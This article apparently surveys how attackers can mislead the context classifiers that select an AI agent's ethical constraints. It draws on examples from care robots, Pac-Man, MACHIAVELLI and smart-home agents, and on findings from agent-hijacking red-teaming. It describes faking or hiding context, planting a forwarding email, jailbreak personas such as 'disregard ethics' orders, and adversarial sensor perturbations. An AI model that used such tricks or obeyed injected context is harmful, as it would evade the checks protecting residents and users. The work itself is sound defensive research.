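# Adversarial attacks on the context classifiers that select an AI agent's ethical constraints

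## How an agent's judgement of the situation decides which constraints apply

An AI agent is a software system, now often a language model with tools, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions such as sending messages, running programs or moving a robot's body. Designers limit what an agent may do with ethical constraints, which are prohibitions and duties such as keeping a patient's records private or calling for help when someone has fallen. Many of these constraints hold only in some circumstances, so the agent must judge what kind of situation it is in before it can know which ones apply. Anyone who can influence that judgement can change which constraints apply without altering the constraints themselves. The agent may go on obeying its rules during such an attack, unlike in the better-known attacks that try to talk a model out of them.

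A care robot in a nursing home might be required to ask before entering a resident's room, except in an emergency, when it must go in at once and call the staff. This rule is close to what people in such homes ask for. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed residents, caregivers, therapists and relatives about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy. One resident was content for the robot to knock, come in and explain itself, but another insisted that it should not enter without permission. A caregiver, talking about residents who want to walk back to their rooms alone, said that safety comes first in some situations. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) discusses a bearing that consent has on the emergency exception. Some robots must act fast to prevent a larger harm, but it is unclear whether a robot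 should ever presume that a person consents.

### From observation to constraint

Call everything the agent has to go on at a given moment its observation, x. For the robot, x includes camera images, sounds, the clock, the appointment list and whatever people tell it. A context classifier, f, assigns the observation to a category, and the result is a label, c = f(x). "Context" here means the kind of situation the agent is in, so far as it bears on which constraints apply. Each label has a constraint set, K(c), and the agent acts under that set:

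x → c = f(x) → K(c) → action

The robot needs only two labels. K(routine) contains the duty to ask and wait for an answer. K(emergency) replaces that duty with a duty to summon help.

The classifier can be a separate model, a handful of rules, or a language model's own reasoning about the situation. Even a single rule with an exception contains a classifier. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes a healthcare robot that opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. The robot's builder must give it some way to recognise undress and distress, and those two judgements together serve as f.

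*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) formalises the chain. When the agent's beliefs fit a certain context, a logical formula called the guard becomes true, and an update function then changes the values or rules the agent reasons with. The guard corresponds to f and the update function to K.

### Why designers let constraints vary

A rule that ignores context fails in situations its author did not foresee. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses a stock example from legal philosophy, in which a rule bans vehicles from a park to protect pedestrians, but an ambulance should be allowed in when someone there needs one.

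Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, point out that nobody can write rules in advance for every task a general-purpose assistant may meet, so fixed rules block too much in some contexts and allow too much in others. They built a prototype, Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task, and compared it with fixed policies on 20 office tasks involving files and email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 12.0 with the contextual policies. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade every action that changes anything, because every task required writing something.

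The contextual policies improved on the loose fixed policy in security, but the evidence for this is thin. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email asking for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a particular address. The loose policy did not block the forwarding. The contextual policies blocked it unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This shows that contextual policies can stop such an attack, but a single email can't show how often they would.

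### Four forms of constraint injection

After the classifier produces a label, the system must apply the selected constraints to the running agent. This step, called constraint injection, takes four forms.

The system can add the constraints as text in a language model's instructions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2026 that safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before any user message) improved a new model's handling of harmful requests.

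An agent's judgement of the situation can switch on rules in a program that works alongside the agent. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes nine such rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, some with several nested "unless" clauses.

A filter, or shield, placed between the agent and the world can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses or executes one. Conseca, for example, checks each proposed command against the task's policy.

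The judgement of the situation can also change the policy, which to an engineer means whatever turns observations into actions, and so give control to a different decision-maker. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi describes how the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5.

These four forms differ a good deal in how firmly they bind the agent. A language model can disregard a sentence in its instructions, while a shield written as ordinary code always returns the same result for the same action. But none of the four checks whether the label c is correct, so if c is wrong, even a shield will reliably enforce the wrong constraint set.

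### Permissive and restrictive errors

The agent should act under K(c*), the constraints for the true context c*, and it does act under K(f(x)), the constraints for the context that the classifier f assigns to the input x. The care robot has four possible combinations of true and assigned context.

| True context, c* | Label, f(x) | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Routine | Asks and waits | Correct |
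| Routine | Emergency | Enters at once | Permissive error: it intrudes on the resident |
| Emergency | Routine | Asks and waits | Restrictive error: help comes late or never |
| Emergency | Emergency | Enters at once and calls the staff | Correct |

A permissive error leaves the agent with weaker constraints than the situation requires, and a restrictive error leaves it with stricter ones. A restrictive error can do more harm than a permissive one. A robot that walks in on someone dressing does a real but limited wrong, while a robot that waits outside the door of a resident who has had a stroke may let that resident die. An attacker can want either error. A thief might want the robot to detect an emergency so that it opens a door, while someone who has hurt a resident might want it to detect nothing unusual so that it doesn't intervene.

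The terms "restrictive" and "permissive" also apply to individual constraints, since contexts cannot always be ranked from lax to strict. When the robot mistakes an emergency for a routine situation, it keeps a duty to ask that should have lapsed, which is a restrictive error, and it lacks the duty to summon help, which is a permissive error.

In both error rows the robot does precisely what its constraint set requires. An auditor who compared its conduct with the rules in force would find no violation. The proof that Dennis and colleagues obtained for a smart-home agent has the same limit. They used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, to establish a safety property:

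□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually attempt to evacuate the house, with B standing for belief. Dennis and colleagues assume that perceptions reach the agent from outside, already formed, so the proof covers only what happens once the agent holds the belief. If the smoke detector misses a fire because it has failed or been tampered with, the family is not evacuated, even though the theorem still holds.

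Some experimental evidence suggests that current models also follow whichever rule they receive. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that control a simulated household robot under house rules, such as knocking and getting permission before entering a closed private room. A separate check with seven leading models reversed the norms in 11 episodes, so that, for instance, the robot should serve children before elders rather than after them. Of the 57 combinations of model and episode that passed under the original norms, 56 also passed under the reversed ones. Kim and colleagues wanted to confirm that their test measures obedience to the supplied norms rather than background knowledge, and the result supports this. It also means that a robot given the wrong rule will probably follow it. The stakes in these episodes were low, though, and a model might well resist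 a reversed rule that put someone in danger.

### Misjudged contexts, bad constraints and disobedience

Harm can also come from a badly written constraint or from an agent that disobeys its constraints. From the outside, both can look like a misjudged context, but they need different fixes.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a bad constraint. An assistive robot that found a person on the floor had to call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person did not assent. The exception protects people who have slipped and do not want help. But an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule would stop the robot from ever calling for one, even if it correctly recognised both the fall and the lack of assent.

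Calinescu and colleagues repaired the rule by limiting the ban to people who are responsive and still withhold assent. The robot must therefore detect responsiveness, for example by asking whether the person is all right and checking for a reaction. Exceptions like this generally make K more humane, but each one adds a judgement about the situation that f can get wrong or an attacker can falsify.

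The same work's example of disobedience is a robot whose engineers inadvertently let it finish its current task before turning to an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when it detects a fall. It drops the errand too late and calls after the four-minute limit. The robot has recognised the fall and the person has assented to the call, so the rule plainly applies and the robot breaks it by calling late.

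An investigator can often tell the three failures apart by giving the agent the true label and rerunning the episode. If the harm disappears, the agent had misjudged the context. If the harm persists while the agent complies with K(c*), the constraint is at fault. If the agent acts against the constraints in force, it has disobeyed. Two of these failures can occur together. The distinction matters because much safety work aims to make agents more obedient, and a more obedient agent with a false label will apply the wrong constraint set more reliably.

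### Ordinary accuracy and repeated attempts

Even without an attacker, a high accuracy rate does not show that f can detect emergencies. If one in a thousand of the robot's room visits involves an emergency, a classifier that labels every visit "routine" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every emergency.

Accuracy doesn't measure how well a classifier withstands an attacker, because it is an average over the observations that arise in ordinary use. An attacker looks for an adversarial input, which is an observation chosen to make the classifier judge wrongly. The risk depends on whether f(x) differs from c* for at least one observation the attacker can bring about, and on how hard that observation is to find. Such inputs can exist even if the classifier has been right on every visit for years.

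Testing an agent against known attacks helps, but it can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for that agent would exploit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent will read. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in developing it. Neither percentage carries over to the care robot, because the model dates from 2024 and a hidden instruction differs from a false context. But the results show that a model can look fairly safe until someone studies it and develops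 attacks for it. Newer models are also vulnerable. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026), over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

Attackers can also try again. Suppose a single attempt to make the robot see an emergency succeeds with probability 0.05, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one reveals nothing about the next. All 20 of 20 attempts fail with probability 0.95^20, which is about 0.36. The chance of at least one success is therefore

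1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. In general it is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n attempts with probability p each. At 5% an attacker passes even odds on the 14th attempt and 90% on the 45th.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so repeating an attack raises its success rate less than independence would imply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites figures from the security firm Gray Swan showing that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would be about 38% and 99%. Similarly, in CAISI's hijacking tests, the average success rate over five malicious tasks was 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25, but with 25 independent attempts at 57%, success would have been practically certain.

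This is probably because targets differ. Suppose that a certain trick never works in half of the nursing home's rooms, because of their layout, and works one time in ten in the other half. The average success rate for a single attempt is again 5%. But the average chance that at least one of 20 attempts on the same room succeeds is only 44%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. In the extreme case, a classifier always gives the same label to the same observation, so repeating an identical input gains nothing.

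Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If he learns from each failure, his chances improve and the simple formula understates the danger. If a hundred robots run the same classifier, an input that deceives one may deceive them all. In the red-teaming competition, CAISI found families of attacks that often worked across different models and scenarios. Dependence can help the defender too, since a nurse who notices the third false alarm may end the series there. The 64% figure shows why small probabilities matter over repeated attempts, but it is a poor forecast for any particular robot.

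### What the attacker can change

All of this depends on the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, the claim that the robot is secure has no definite meaning. A visitor who wants to get into a resident's room can make noises in the corridor and talk to the robot, but probably does not know how f works. A dishonest employee may be able to edit the appointment list. An intruder on the home's network might alter the camera images. A defence that stops the visitor may not stop the intruder, so the different classes of attack need separate treatment.

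The most useful distinction in a threat model is usually between trusted input, which the designer assumes the attacker cannot alter, and all other input, which is untrusted. Tsai and Bagdasarian make this distinction explicit, treating timestamps as trusted and third-party emails as untrusted. Their attacker can affect the agent only by changing part of the context, for instance by sending an email. The component that writes the policy receives only the user's request and trusted information, while the agent doing the work may read everything. A malicious email can therefore mislead the agent but cannot loosen the policy that limits the agent's actions.

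Trust in this sense is an assumption that can be wrong. The Conseca prototype treats file and folder names as trusted, which is reasonable only if outsiders cannot choose them. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that trusting more information makes the policy fit the task better but gives an attacker more openings. They also admit that the scheme fails for some requests. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email says, for example, the policy writer cannot tell which actions to allow without reading the email.

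The care robot has the same problem, but worse. Its trusted input might consist of the wired fire alarm, the staff's call system and the clock. If f used only these, a visitor could not stage an emergency. But many real emergencies can be detected only through untrusted input, such as a cry or a thud behind a closed door, and a robot that ignored those would fail the residents who most need it. The designer could let a cry trigger a call to the staff but let only trusted input suspend the duty to ask. This would prevent most of what an attacker could achieve with a false cry, but a resident who had really fallen would have to wait for a nurse.

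## Agents whose ethical rules are switched on by context

The care robot is hypothetical, but researchers have built agents whose ethical rules take effect only in certain situations. The simplest of these agents plays Pac-Man.

### A Pac-Man agent that switches between two policies

In Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating either of the maze's two capsules leaves the ghosts "scared" for a short time, during which the player can eat them for extra points. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) gave their agent one ethical rule, which was not to eat ghosts. The rule stands in for a social norm that means giving up reward, since a ghost is worth 200 points and a dot only 10.

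The agent had to infer the rule from 100 recorded games in which the player avoided eating ghosts. A program played these games, making a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. Noothigattu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, and obtained a large penalty for eating ghosts. A policy trained on the inferred rewards, π_C, averaged 1,269 points a game and ate about one ghost every 33 games. A second policy, π_R, trained only on the game's ordinary points, averaged 1,676.

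A contextual bandit decides at every step which of the two policies controls the agent. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few options and learns from the reward each choice brings. A contextual bandit also uses information about the current situation. Its inputs here were a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The bandit therefore serves as the context classifier f, and it injects the constraint by changing the policy.

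During training, the bandit received this reward after each step:

λ(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R)

Here r_C is the immediate reward under the inferred rules and r_R is the immediate reward in the game. V_C and V_R estimate the future rewards of each kind that the agent can expect from its new position, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1 to determine how much weight the inferred rules get relative to the game reward. The bandit would always choose π_R at λ = 0 and π_C at λ = 1.

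As λ rose, the number of ghosts the agent ate fell abruptly rather than gradually. It ate many when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when λ was above 0.22. A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. After rescaling, the inferred penalty for eating a ghost is about 930 points, while the game reward is 200. If later rewards are ignored, eating a ghost is worthwhile only when 200(1 − λ) is greater than 930λ, or when λ is below about 0.18. The later rewards presumably explain why the observed threshold was somewhat higher.

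For moderate values of λ, the bandit learned to play π_R while no ghost was scared, switch to π_C when the agent ate a capsule, and switch back when the effect wore off. The agent cannot break the rule when there is no ghost it could eat, so it loses nothing by being greedy then. Noothigattu and colleagues value this design's transparency, because an observer can see which policy made each move. The observer could not see, however, whether the bandit had the right distance.

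Noothigattu and colleagues did not test the agent against an attacker, but its weak point appears to be the single distance that the bandit uses to choose a policy. If someone falsified that distance so that no ghost seemed scared, the bandit would hand control to π_R. In this game, that would do harm only if π_R itself still had accurate information, in which case it would probably hunt the scared ghost for its 200 points. If π_R received the same false information, the agent would keep the rule by luck, because π_R would mistake the ghost for a dangerous one and run away to avoid losing 500 points in a collision.

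Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that nothing in this design deserves to be called moral. The rewards behind π_C combine the penalty for eating ghosts with points for eating dots and winning, so there is no separate moral standard by which to judge the agent's actions right or wrong. This is a fair criticism of what the agent has learned, but it matters less for the study of attacks, because researchers can measure an attack's effect by counting the ghosts the agent eats.

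### Text classifiers that change the odds of each action

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Annotations record which actions involve deception, killing, theft and so on. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took agents trained only to score points and added ethical control during play, without retraining them. It used ten of the games, with a separate agent for each.

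They also trained 15 text classifiers: ten for kinds of ethical violation, four for kinds of power-seeking, and one for disutility, meaning harm to other characters' well-being. Each classifier takes a scene and one possible action and estimates whether the action has the relevant attribute. The classifiers score each action in its setting directly, without labeling the context as, for example, an "emergency", so f and K merge into a single score.

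A standard function called softmax turns the scores for all available actions into probabilities, P_attribute, which favour the actions that seem free of violations. The same function turns the original agent's estimates of future points into probabilities, P_RL. The agent then acts on a weighted average of the two:

π(a) = (1 − α)P_RL(a) + αP_attribute(a)

At α = 0 the classifiers have no influence, and at α = 1 they have complete control.

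The table gives points as a percentage of those available. Its other columns show harm relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
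| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |

With equal weights, the classifiers lowered the violations score by about 62 points and the power-seeking score by about 67. The effect on a targeted attribute could be larger. At α = 1, the score for killing fell from 162 to 50, and the score for deception fell from 142 to 65.

These improvements are less impressive when compared with random play. At α = 0.5 the agent commits about as many violations as a random player and loses nearly half its points. Its violation count is high partly because each shaped agent targeted one attribute at a time, so the total includes violations that nothing discouraged. But the agent in the last row, which Mujtaba and colleagues trained with penalties for harmful actions using a method from the benchmark's creators, commits only slightly more violations and keeps 93% of the points. The main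 advantage of shaping during play is that a designer can adjust it without retraining. The reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and the pursuit of money were also not statistically significant, because there were only ten games and the differences between them were large.

The classifiers were 88.8% accurate on average and detected 89.6% of the actions that had the target attribute. But such actions are rare, so most of the flagged actions were false positives. The figures for killing imply that only about one in nine actions flagged as killing actually involved it. The fairness classifier was only 67% accurate, and steering by it worked poorly, which Mujtaba and colleagues attribute to its errors.

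Mujtaba and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker either, but one of their experiments indicates how strongly the classifiers can affect the agent's behaviour. They reversed the shaping in the agent with the artificial conscience, so that it favoured violations. At α = 0.8, deception rose from 98 to 162, above the 142 of the agent trained only for points. They wanted to show that designers can undo earlier training if its goals turn out to be wrong. This suggests that an attacker who controlled the classifiers' output could undo it too. Controlling that output through the text of a scene would be harder than reversing a sign in the program, and the experiment does not show how much harder.

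### The cost of a wrong judgement

The formula for mixing shows what an attacker could gain. Suppose the agent can choose between a harmful and a harmless action. The reward policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a correct classifier gives 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 0.5, the mix is

harmful: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

harmless: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

Now suppose an attacker misleads the classifier into giving 0.5 and 0.5. The mix becomes

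harmful: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

harmless: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities now does harm 65% of the time instead of 45%. An agent that always takes the most likely action goes from never doing harm in this situation to always doing it.

An attacker only needs to make the harmful action look as good as the alternative. Softmax compares the actions' scores with one another, so two actions with equal scores get a probability of 0.5 each, however low those scores are.

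A hard switch like the one in the Pac-Man agent behaves differently. Suppose it gives full control to a cautious policy, with the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, when it detects that something moral is at stake, and full control to the reward policy when it does not. The probability of harm is then:

| Design | Correct judgement | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Hard switch | 0.10 | 0.80 |

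If the attacker succeeds in a fraction q of cases, the average probability of harm is 0.45 + 0.2q with mixing and 0.1 + 0.7q with the switch. The two are equal at q = 0.7, so with these numbers the switch is safer unless the attacker succeeds more than 70% of the time. The numbers are invented, and others would move the break-even point, but mixing always weakens the effect of correct judgements as well as mistaken ones. With α = 0.5, the harmful action still has a probability of 0.4 even if the classifier is perfect.

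The worst case is also worse with mixing. If the attacker makes the classifier favour the harmful action with certainty, the mix gives that action a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.8 when there is no ethical component.

The method is also weak when the agent has to avoid several kinds of violation at once. It weights them equally, so a single classifier that detects harm has almost no effect if the others do not. Suppose one of ten classifiers gives the harmful action a probability of 0, while the other nine detect no difference and give it 0.5. Their average is 0.45, and the mix gives the harmful action 0.625. Mujtaba and colleagues mostly steered by one attribute at a time, and they acknowledge that real applications would need unequal weights.

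### Rules that a logical condition switches on

The smart-home agent of Dennis and colleagues uses explicit rules, with guards and update functions, instead of learned policies. In a fixed cycle, it reads its sensors, draws further conclusions, and checks which guards are true. It then starts from a default set of values and applies the update for each true guard. An ethical reasoner lists the permissible actions, and the agent carries out one of them.

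One version of the agent follows Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. It can quieten noisy children by turning on a games console. If a parent wants quiet to watch television, the agent declines, because it would be using the children for a purpose that does not benefit them. If the parent is wrapping Christmas presents, the agent turns the console on, because the children will benefit from the presents. A parent could get a quiet evening of television by making the agent believe that there were presents to wrap. This follows from the agent's rules, but Dennis and colleagues did not test it or any other deception.

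The model checker used for their evacuation proof treats the truth of each guard as an input that can change at any time. It examines every combination of contexts and every order in which they can follow one another. This rules out, for example, a flaw that would make the agent ignore a fire if the alarm came at night while a parent was wrapping presents, a combination that ordinary testing might never try.

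The proof must assume that the reported context is correct, because the checker examines only the agent's program. To prove that the agent evacuates whenever there really is a fire, Dennis and colleagues would need to model the smoke detector and everything that can interfere with it, including anything an attacker can do. The proof would then depend on the accuracy of that model.

In this implementation, the agent treats any statement that is not among its beliefs as false, which probably makes it easier to deceive. A missing fire alarm has the same effect as a report that there is no fire, so an attacker who can block a signal presumably does not need to forge one. Designers can avoid this by making an agent treat missing information as uncertainty, as some shields do.

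*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build such rules into a robot's software. The approach is called CO-SLEEC, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules it handles. Each exception to a rule becomes a layer, an alternative version of the robot's behaviour. A Context Listener component monitors the conditions for the exceptions, and another component activates the layers that apply.

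Their example is the healthcare robot's curtain rule. An exception applies only if its own condition and all the earlier ones hold, so distress makes a difference only when the user is also undressed:

| Undressed | Distressed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Opens the curtains |
| Yes | No | Refuses and explains |
| Yes | Yes | Warns the user and opens the curtains |

Someone who wants the curtains open while the user is undressed could therefore hide the undress from the robot or make the user seem distressed. This is also an inference from the rule. Casadei and colleagues describe the design in a three-page abstract and report no tests of it, with or without an attacker. The design collects the judgements about context in one component, so engineers know where to add checks. This may also make attacks easier, because an attacker has only one component to deceive.

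Another architecture, GRACE, adds a second check. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into a Moral Module that works out which kinds of action are permissible, a Decision-Making Module that chooses an action, and a Guard that blocks the action if it is not of a permitted kind. In the paper's example, a patient tells an AI therapist that he plans to hurt himself. If the therapist tries to report the danger by telephone, the Guard can stop it from calling a number that is not an emergency number.

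This protects against a decision-maker that disobeys or makes a mistake. But all three modules receive the same observation of the world, so a false observation may well mislead the Moral Module and the Guard in the same way. This is again an inference, because Jahn and colleagues leave robustness tests to future work. Their design also includes an outside adviser, such as a human overseer, whose observations may differ from the agent's. The adviser might notice the deception, but normally gives feedback only after the agent has acted.

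### Constraints that no context can switch off

One response to these weaknesses is to make the most important constraints independent of the classifier. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built an oversight agent that checks another agent's plans before that agent carries them out. Users choose sets of rules, such as a vegan diet or suitability for schoolchildren, and set how strictly each should apply on a scale from 1 to 5. A "universal ethical floor" applies whatever the user has chosen. The oversight agent can allow a plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user to clarify.

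If an attacker tricks such a system into using the wrong set of rules, the floor still applies, because its rules hold in every context. In the worked example, a floor that forbids the harmful action would reduce that action's probability from 0.65 to 0, however badly the attacker misled the classifier.

The floor works only if it detects that an action is harmful. A ban on killing may apply in every context, but the system must still determine whether a given action would kill someone. If the floor misses one harmful action in ten, which is about the average miss rate of the MACHIAVELLI classifiers, and its errors are independent of the context classifier's, the probability of harm is 0.065. If the same false text causes both to fail, the floor may not help at all. A strict ban that relied on the MACHIAVELLI classifier for killing would also block about eight harmless actions for every killing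 it prevented.

Watson and colleagues report that their overseer reduced harm scores by up to 98.3%. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system refused every harmful task in the AgentHarm benchmark. These are good results, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who makes a harmful action look appropriate, because a system can refuse an openly harmful request without detecting a false context.

Many constraints also cannot go into the floor. The care robot's duty to ask before entering has to lapse in an emergency, or people would die. The Pac-Man rule is a better candidate, because eating ghosts is wrong at every point in the game. The bandit switches policies only because π_R collects more points when there is no ghost to eat. If a shield blocked every move onto a scared ghost, π_R could play the whole game and the switch would be unnecessary, but the shield would still have to tell scared ghosts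 from dangerous ones.

### Training morality into the model

The other response is to rely less on rules added at run time and train the model to behave well whatever its instructions. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested how well such training withstands attack. Language models with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better if they cooperate. Some models earned extra reward for moral actions, and others for moral reasoning, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

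Singh then gave the models 30 stories that each ended in a choice of four actions. Each action had a score from 0 (best) to 1 for features such as harm, deception and selfishness. Five types of attack each added a persona to the system prompt: an appeal to practical outcomes, an appeal to expert authority, role-play as a fictional character, a claim that true morality is the reverse of ordinary morality, and a direct order to disregard ethics.

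In the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, the attacks worsened the average score by 0.162. After training on moral reasoning, they worsened it by only 0.031, and training on moral actions gave almost the same result. In a larger experiment with 205 stories, Singh also included personas in a quarter of the training episodes, and the attacks' effect fell from 0.175 to 0.030. Training with the same personas but random rewards reduced the effect only to 0.168. The resistance therefore came from the moral content of the rewards, not from exposure to personas alone.

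The training lowered the model's accuracy from 78.0% to 66.5% on the ETHICS benchmark, which here asked whether conduct was wrong or whether a reason was acceptable. Singh checked that the drop reflected different judgements and not badly formatted answers. The loss is serious for an agent whose rules depend on context, because the agent must recognise that an action is wrong before it can avoid it.

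The resistance was also uneven. Role-play as a fictional character still raised the trained 27-billion-parameter model's score from 0.032 to 0.125, though the untrained model reached 0.265. Training gave the 9-billion-parameter model no protection against role-play, and the results for the 8-billion-parameter model were inconclusive. The scores for the stories reflect one research group's judgements, and nobody had compared the grader's verdicts with human ones.

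Singh also tried a simple form of constraint injection, placing a safety instruction before the persona. In the largest model, this reduced the harm from role-play by between 1% and 14%. Against the direct order, it worsened the untrained model's score from 0.201 to 0.270. In the smaller models, it often made role-play more harmful. Anthropic found that safety instructions helped a much newer model, so these failures may not carry over to current systems, but they are a reason to test such instructions against an attacker before relying on them.

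Most of these attacks try to change the model's values or its idea of who it is, without changing the facts of the story. An attack on the context instead changes what the model believes is happening. A care robot with excellent values will leave a resident lying on the floor if it wrongly believes she is asleep. Singh's direct order comes closest to a false context, because it falsely states that the system has suspended ethical reasoning for an evaluation. The trained model resisted it well, with a score of 0.053 compared with 0.032 without an attack. This is encouraging, but the model could still read the true facts of each story, and an attacker who controls the robot's camera or its messages may be able to hide them all.

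## Small changes to sensor readings that hide a danger

An attacker who can alter a robot's sensor readings may need to alter them only slightly. When a classifier combines many readings, errors too small to matter individually can change the label if they all shift the result in the same direction. Researchers call such a deliberate change an adversarial perturbation.

### How small errors add up

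Suppose the care robot judges whether a resident has fallen from 100 pressure readings in a floor mat, each between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies every reading x_i by a fixed weight w_i and adds up the results:

s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_100x_100

A score above zero means "emergency" and any other score means "routine". If an attacker changes each reading by some amount d_i, the score changes by the sum of the products w_i d_i. If no reading can change by more than e in either direction, no product can be larger than e|w_i|, so

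|s(x + d) − s(x)| ≤ e(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_100|)

The attacker reaches this maximum when every change pushes the score the same way. If each of the 100 weights has size 0.1, their sizes add up to 10, so changing every reading by 0.05 can move the score by 0.5. A fall that scores 0.4 on the true readings then scores −0.1, so the robot treats it as routine, though changes of 0.04 would have been just enough.

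Random errors of the same size move the score far less, because most of them cancel out. If each reading is off by 0.05 in a random direction, the score typically moves by about 0.05 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.05. To hide the fall, at least 90 of the 100 errors would have to move the score in the wrong direction, which practically never happens by chance. A designer who tested this classifier with random noise would conclude it was safe. The difference grows with the number of readings, because the attacker's effect is proportional to that number, while the effect of noise is proportional only to its square root.

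In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep neural networks are vulnerable because they are built from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. They treated a network as if it were linear around each image and changed every pixel in the direction that this approximation predicted would increase the network's error. A network that read handwritten digits then misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were large, at a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits.

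This explanation is at best incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. The simple formula also doesn't work for deep networks, because adding up their weights doesn't give exactly how far the output can move. But coordinated small changes can still mislead a deep network where random ones of the same size would not. Goodfellow and colleagues also stress that an input that misleads one network often misleads others with different designs and training data. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an attack using a copy of the target network.

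"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" showed that adversarial training can make a network more resistant to these changes. In this method, the designer alters training examples as an attacker would and teaches the network to label them correctly. This cut the network's error rate on altered images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

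The 17.9% applies to the attack used in training. Other researchers soon developed multi-step attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, describes these as part of a long cycle of defences and new attacks. Making a classifier resistant to attack also still reduces its accuracy. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), even the most robust image classifiers are 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the median standard model.

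### An agent that must stay below a cost limit

A robot's controller acts on new readings many times a minute, so a controller that misreads its situation can repeat the same mistake. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, studied this problem in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect reward while keeping a separate quantity, called the cost, below a limit. The agents were small simulated robots and the work is several years old, but researchers still use its attacks and trained agents.

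V_r(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect and V_c(π) is the total cost, with later amounts counting for slightly less. The agent should

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

where κ is the cost limit. The attacker replaces the true state, s, with a false one, ν(s), that differs from it by at most ε in each coordinate. The agent then chooses its action with the probabilities π(a | ν(s)), but the effects of that action depend on s.

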